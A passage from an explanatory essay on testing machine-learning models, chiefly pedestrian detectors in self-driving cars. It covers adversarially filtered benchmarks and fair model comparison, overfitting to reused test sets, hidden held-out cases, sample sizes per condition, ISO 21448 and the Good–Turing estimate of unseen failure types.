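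The weights also depend on the recorded frequencies. The 2021 recordings came from dry highways in daylight, so the crash rate applies to those conditions. Dangerous manoeuvres are rare in any recording, and if the researchers overestimate the frequency of one by a factor of three, every crash it causes counts three times as much as it should. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) notes that a very short test may not settle on an accurate value. The other vehicles on the test tracks were virtual, so the results provide little evidence about whether a car's cameras would detect real ones.

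### Comparing models on one model's failures

A curated set can also be unfair when a buyer uses it to compare models. Suppose two equally good detectors each miss 100 pedestrians in 10,000 images, with 11 misses in common. On a test made of the first detector's 100 misses, the first detector scores 0% and the second scores 89%. On a test made of the second detector's misses, the scores are reversed.

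Bowman and Dahl (2021) made this objection in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* Language models were scoring so highly on the standard benchmarks that some researchers had begun collecting only examples that an existing model got wrong. The organisers of one such project, DynaBench, argued that ordinary benchmarks saturate, contain accidental clues and encourage overfitting. Bowman and Dahl agreed with these criticisms but opposed the solution. A new model can do well on such a set by making fewer errors than the old one, or by making different errors that the set doesn't contain. Researchers therefore have an incentive to build models that are "different without being better", for instance by avoiding the old model's training data. The set may also omit skills that the old model had, so a new model could lack them without scoring any lower.

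In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objection with 18 language models and four datasets. Each model in turn served as the *adversary*, the model used to select the hard examples. The researchers had simple classifiers answer each question from the adversary's internal representation of it, and removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions.

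A model almost always fell several places in the rankings when it had been the adversary used to filter the questions, and it never rose. The rankings also changed from one adversary to another, even when each model's results on its own set were excluded. Human annotators had disagreed on many of the remaining questions, so contested labels had a large influence on the result.

Phang and colleagues also looked at examples that people had written to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such dataset, that model was RoBERTa-large, which scored markedly below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. The study compared few datasets of this kind, and all its models are small and old by today's standards.

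The experiments also support part of the case for adversarial collection, because stronger adversaries generally produced sets that were harder for the other models too. On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered by the strongest adversary. Some instability in the rankings is expected when all the scores are close to chance, because a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On two datasets of commonsense questions, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. So the sets contain questions that are hard for models in general and some that are hard mainly for the adversary.

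The carmaker can therefore use its own detector's failures to improve that detector, but shouldn't use them to choose between its detector and a supplier's. Pooling failures from both makes the comparison fairer, provided testers find each detector's failures through the same search with the same effort. Comparisons with a third detector that contributed no failures are still unfair. Phang and colleagues suggest using a diverse group of adversaries, which reduces the disadvantage to any one model. Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition that measures how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. If testers need two hours per failure for one detector and ten minutes for another, the difference favours the first detector and doesn't depend on a set built against either.

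The choice of cases can bias results even when testers make it without using a model. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation*, a 2021 workshop paper, generated several stress tests from naturally occurring data and found that the choice of samples could change the conclusions about competing training methods. Testers should therefore fix their selection rules before they see how the models score.

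### When developers tune to the set

A curated set becomes less informative as developers use it, partly because they choose the version that scores best on it, and that version may owe some of its score to luck. Suppose developers train 20 versions of a detector, each of which would pass 70% of all cases of some hard kind. On a set of 200 such cases, chance moves each score by about 3 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 76% if their errors are unrelated. On 200 new cases, the same version should score about 70%. If the developers instead picked the best version on 10,000 random images, where each misses 1%, the chosen version would appear to miss about 0.8%. The distortion is much smaller in percentage points because the test is much larger. Curated sets are usually small, so repeated use makes them less informative quickly.

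Developers also read the failed cases and fix them one by one, which they are less likely to do with a large random test. A pass may then show only that they fixed those particular cases. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, for example, simulated cars passed all their stored failure cases but still hit walls in random tests.

Reuse appears to be less of a problem for large random tests. After years of reuse, the two image benchmarks mentioned at the start still ranked models in largely the right order. It would be unwise to expect the same of 200 hard cases that developers have studied individually. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that a whole research community can overfit by reusing the same test sets. Two of the papers they sampled still used a dataset from 2003. For language models, the cases may also leak into the training data. Berrada and colleagues conclude that evaluation needs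 a continuing supply of new data.

A carmaker can detect the problem by hiding part of the set from its developers. It collects 400 cases, gives developers a random 200, and keeps the rest with a separate team. All cases from the same incident must go into the same half. If the detector passes 95% of the open cases and 80% of the hidden ones, the 15-point gap is nearly five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the carmaker should use the hidden score.

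Hidden cases also become a less reliable test if developers learn their score after every change. The separate team can slow this by testing only release candidates and reporting only whether each passed. It should also replace the cases from time to time. Once developers have seen the old cases, the team can add them to the regression tests. Familiarity matters less there because regression tests check whether known failures have returned.

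Renewing the set makes scores from different years hard to compare. If the carmaker builds each year's set from the current detector's failures, that detector starts at 0% every year, however good it has become. To compare the old and new versions, the carmaker can run both on the same new cases, chosen without using either version's results. It can also record how much searching it takes to find each new failure. In the experiments by Dreossi and colleagues, the growing search time was a better sign of progress than the score on any set.

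### When a set is large enough

The number of cases that a tester needs depends on the purpose. For comparing models, hard cases are efficient. Bowman and Dahl put the number needed to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy at a few thousand, and the number for an improvement from 98% to 98.1% at about 100 times as many. (The increase is closer to tenfold if the two models also disagree less often as they improve.)

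To ensure coverage, the tester can require a minimum number of cases for each combination of conditions. The detector has 24 pairs of extremes, and 300 images without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate for one pair at 1%. Testing every pair this way takes up to 7,200 images, or fewer if an image with three extremes counts towards all three of its pairs.

A uniform minimum ignores how common and how harmful the failures are. The carmaker could instead decide that no stratum may add more than 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, after multiplying by severity. With severity $c_s$ and a limit of $b$, the number of failure-free cases required is about

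$$n_s = \frac{3\,w_s c_s}{b}$$

A pair of extremes that makes up 0.25% of use and has a severity of 1 needs 75 images, which bound its failure rate at 4%. If a miss there is ten times as harmful, the pair needs 750 images. This rule alone would let the detector fail often on people who are rarely on the road, such as small children in near darkness. They have as much claim to be detected as anyone else, so the carmaker may want to add a maximum failure rate that applies to every group.

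All these targets concern conditions the tester has thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector failing to register a child. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Test them and reduce the risk | Search for them |
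| Not hazardous | Confirm that the car handles them | No action possible until somebody finds them |

Developers have to argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazards is acceptably low. A curated set provides evidence about the known hazards. Testers can add newly discovered hazards to the set, but they can't infer from its size how many are still missing.

A random test gives some idea of this through the *Good–Turing estimate*, which grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose the detector misses 98 pedestrians in 10,000 random images. Testers sort the misses into types, and 12 types appear exactly once. The chance that the next image produces a type of failure not seen before is about

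$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.12\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of runs. In the next 1,000 images, the carmaker should expect roughly one miss of a new type.

The reasoning is short. If type $j$ occurs with probability $p_j$, the chance of seeing it exactly once in $n$ runs is $n p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives

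$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is also the chance that the $n$th run produces a type that none of the previous $n-1$ runs produced, because the type must occur now, with probability $p_j$, and must not have occurred in any earlier run. The number of types seen once therefore indicates how much the tester hasn't yet seen.

The estimate can't be calculated from a curated set because it requires runs sampled independently and at random from the conditions of future use. The detector also has to stay the same, since retraining may create new types of failure, and testers have to notice every failure. With only 12 types, the estimate is rough, because chance could easily have produced 8 or 17. It gives the total probability of the unseen types, but not how many there are or how much harm they would do.

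The estimate also depends on how testers sort the failures. If they treat each of the 98 misses as its own type, the estimate rises to 0.98%, the detector's entire failure rate. If they label every miss "failed to detect a pedestrian", there is one type, seen 98 times, and the estimate is zero. The estimate is useful only if the failures in each type share a cause, so testers have to investigate the misses before they count them.
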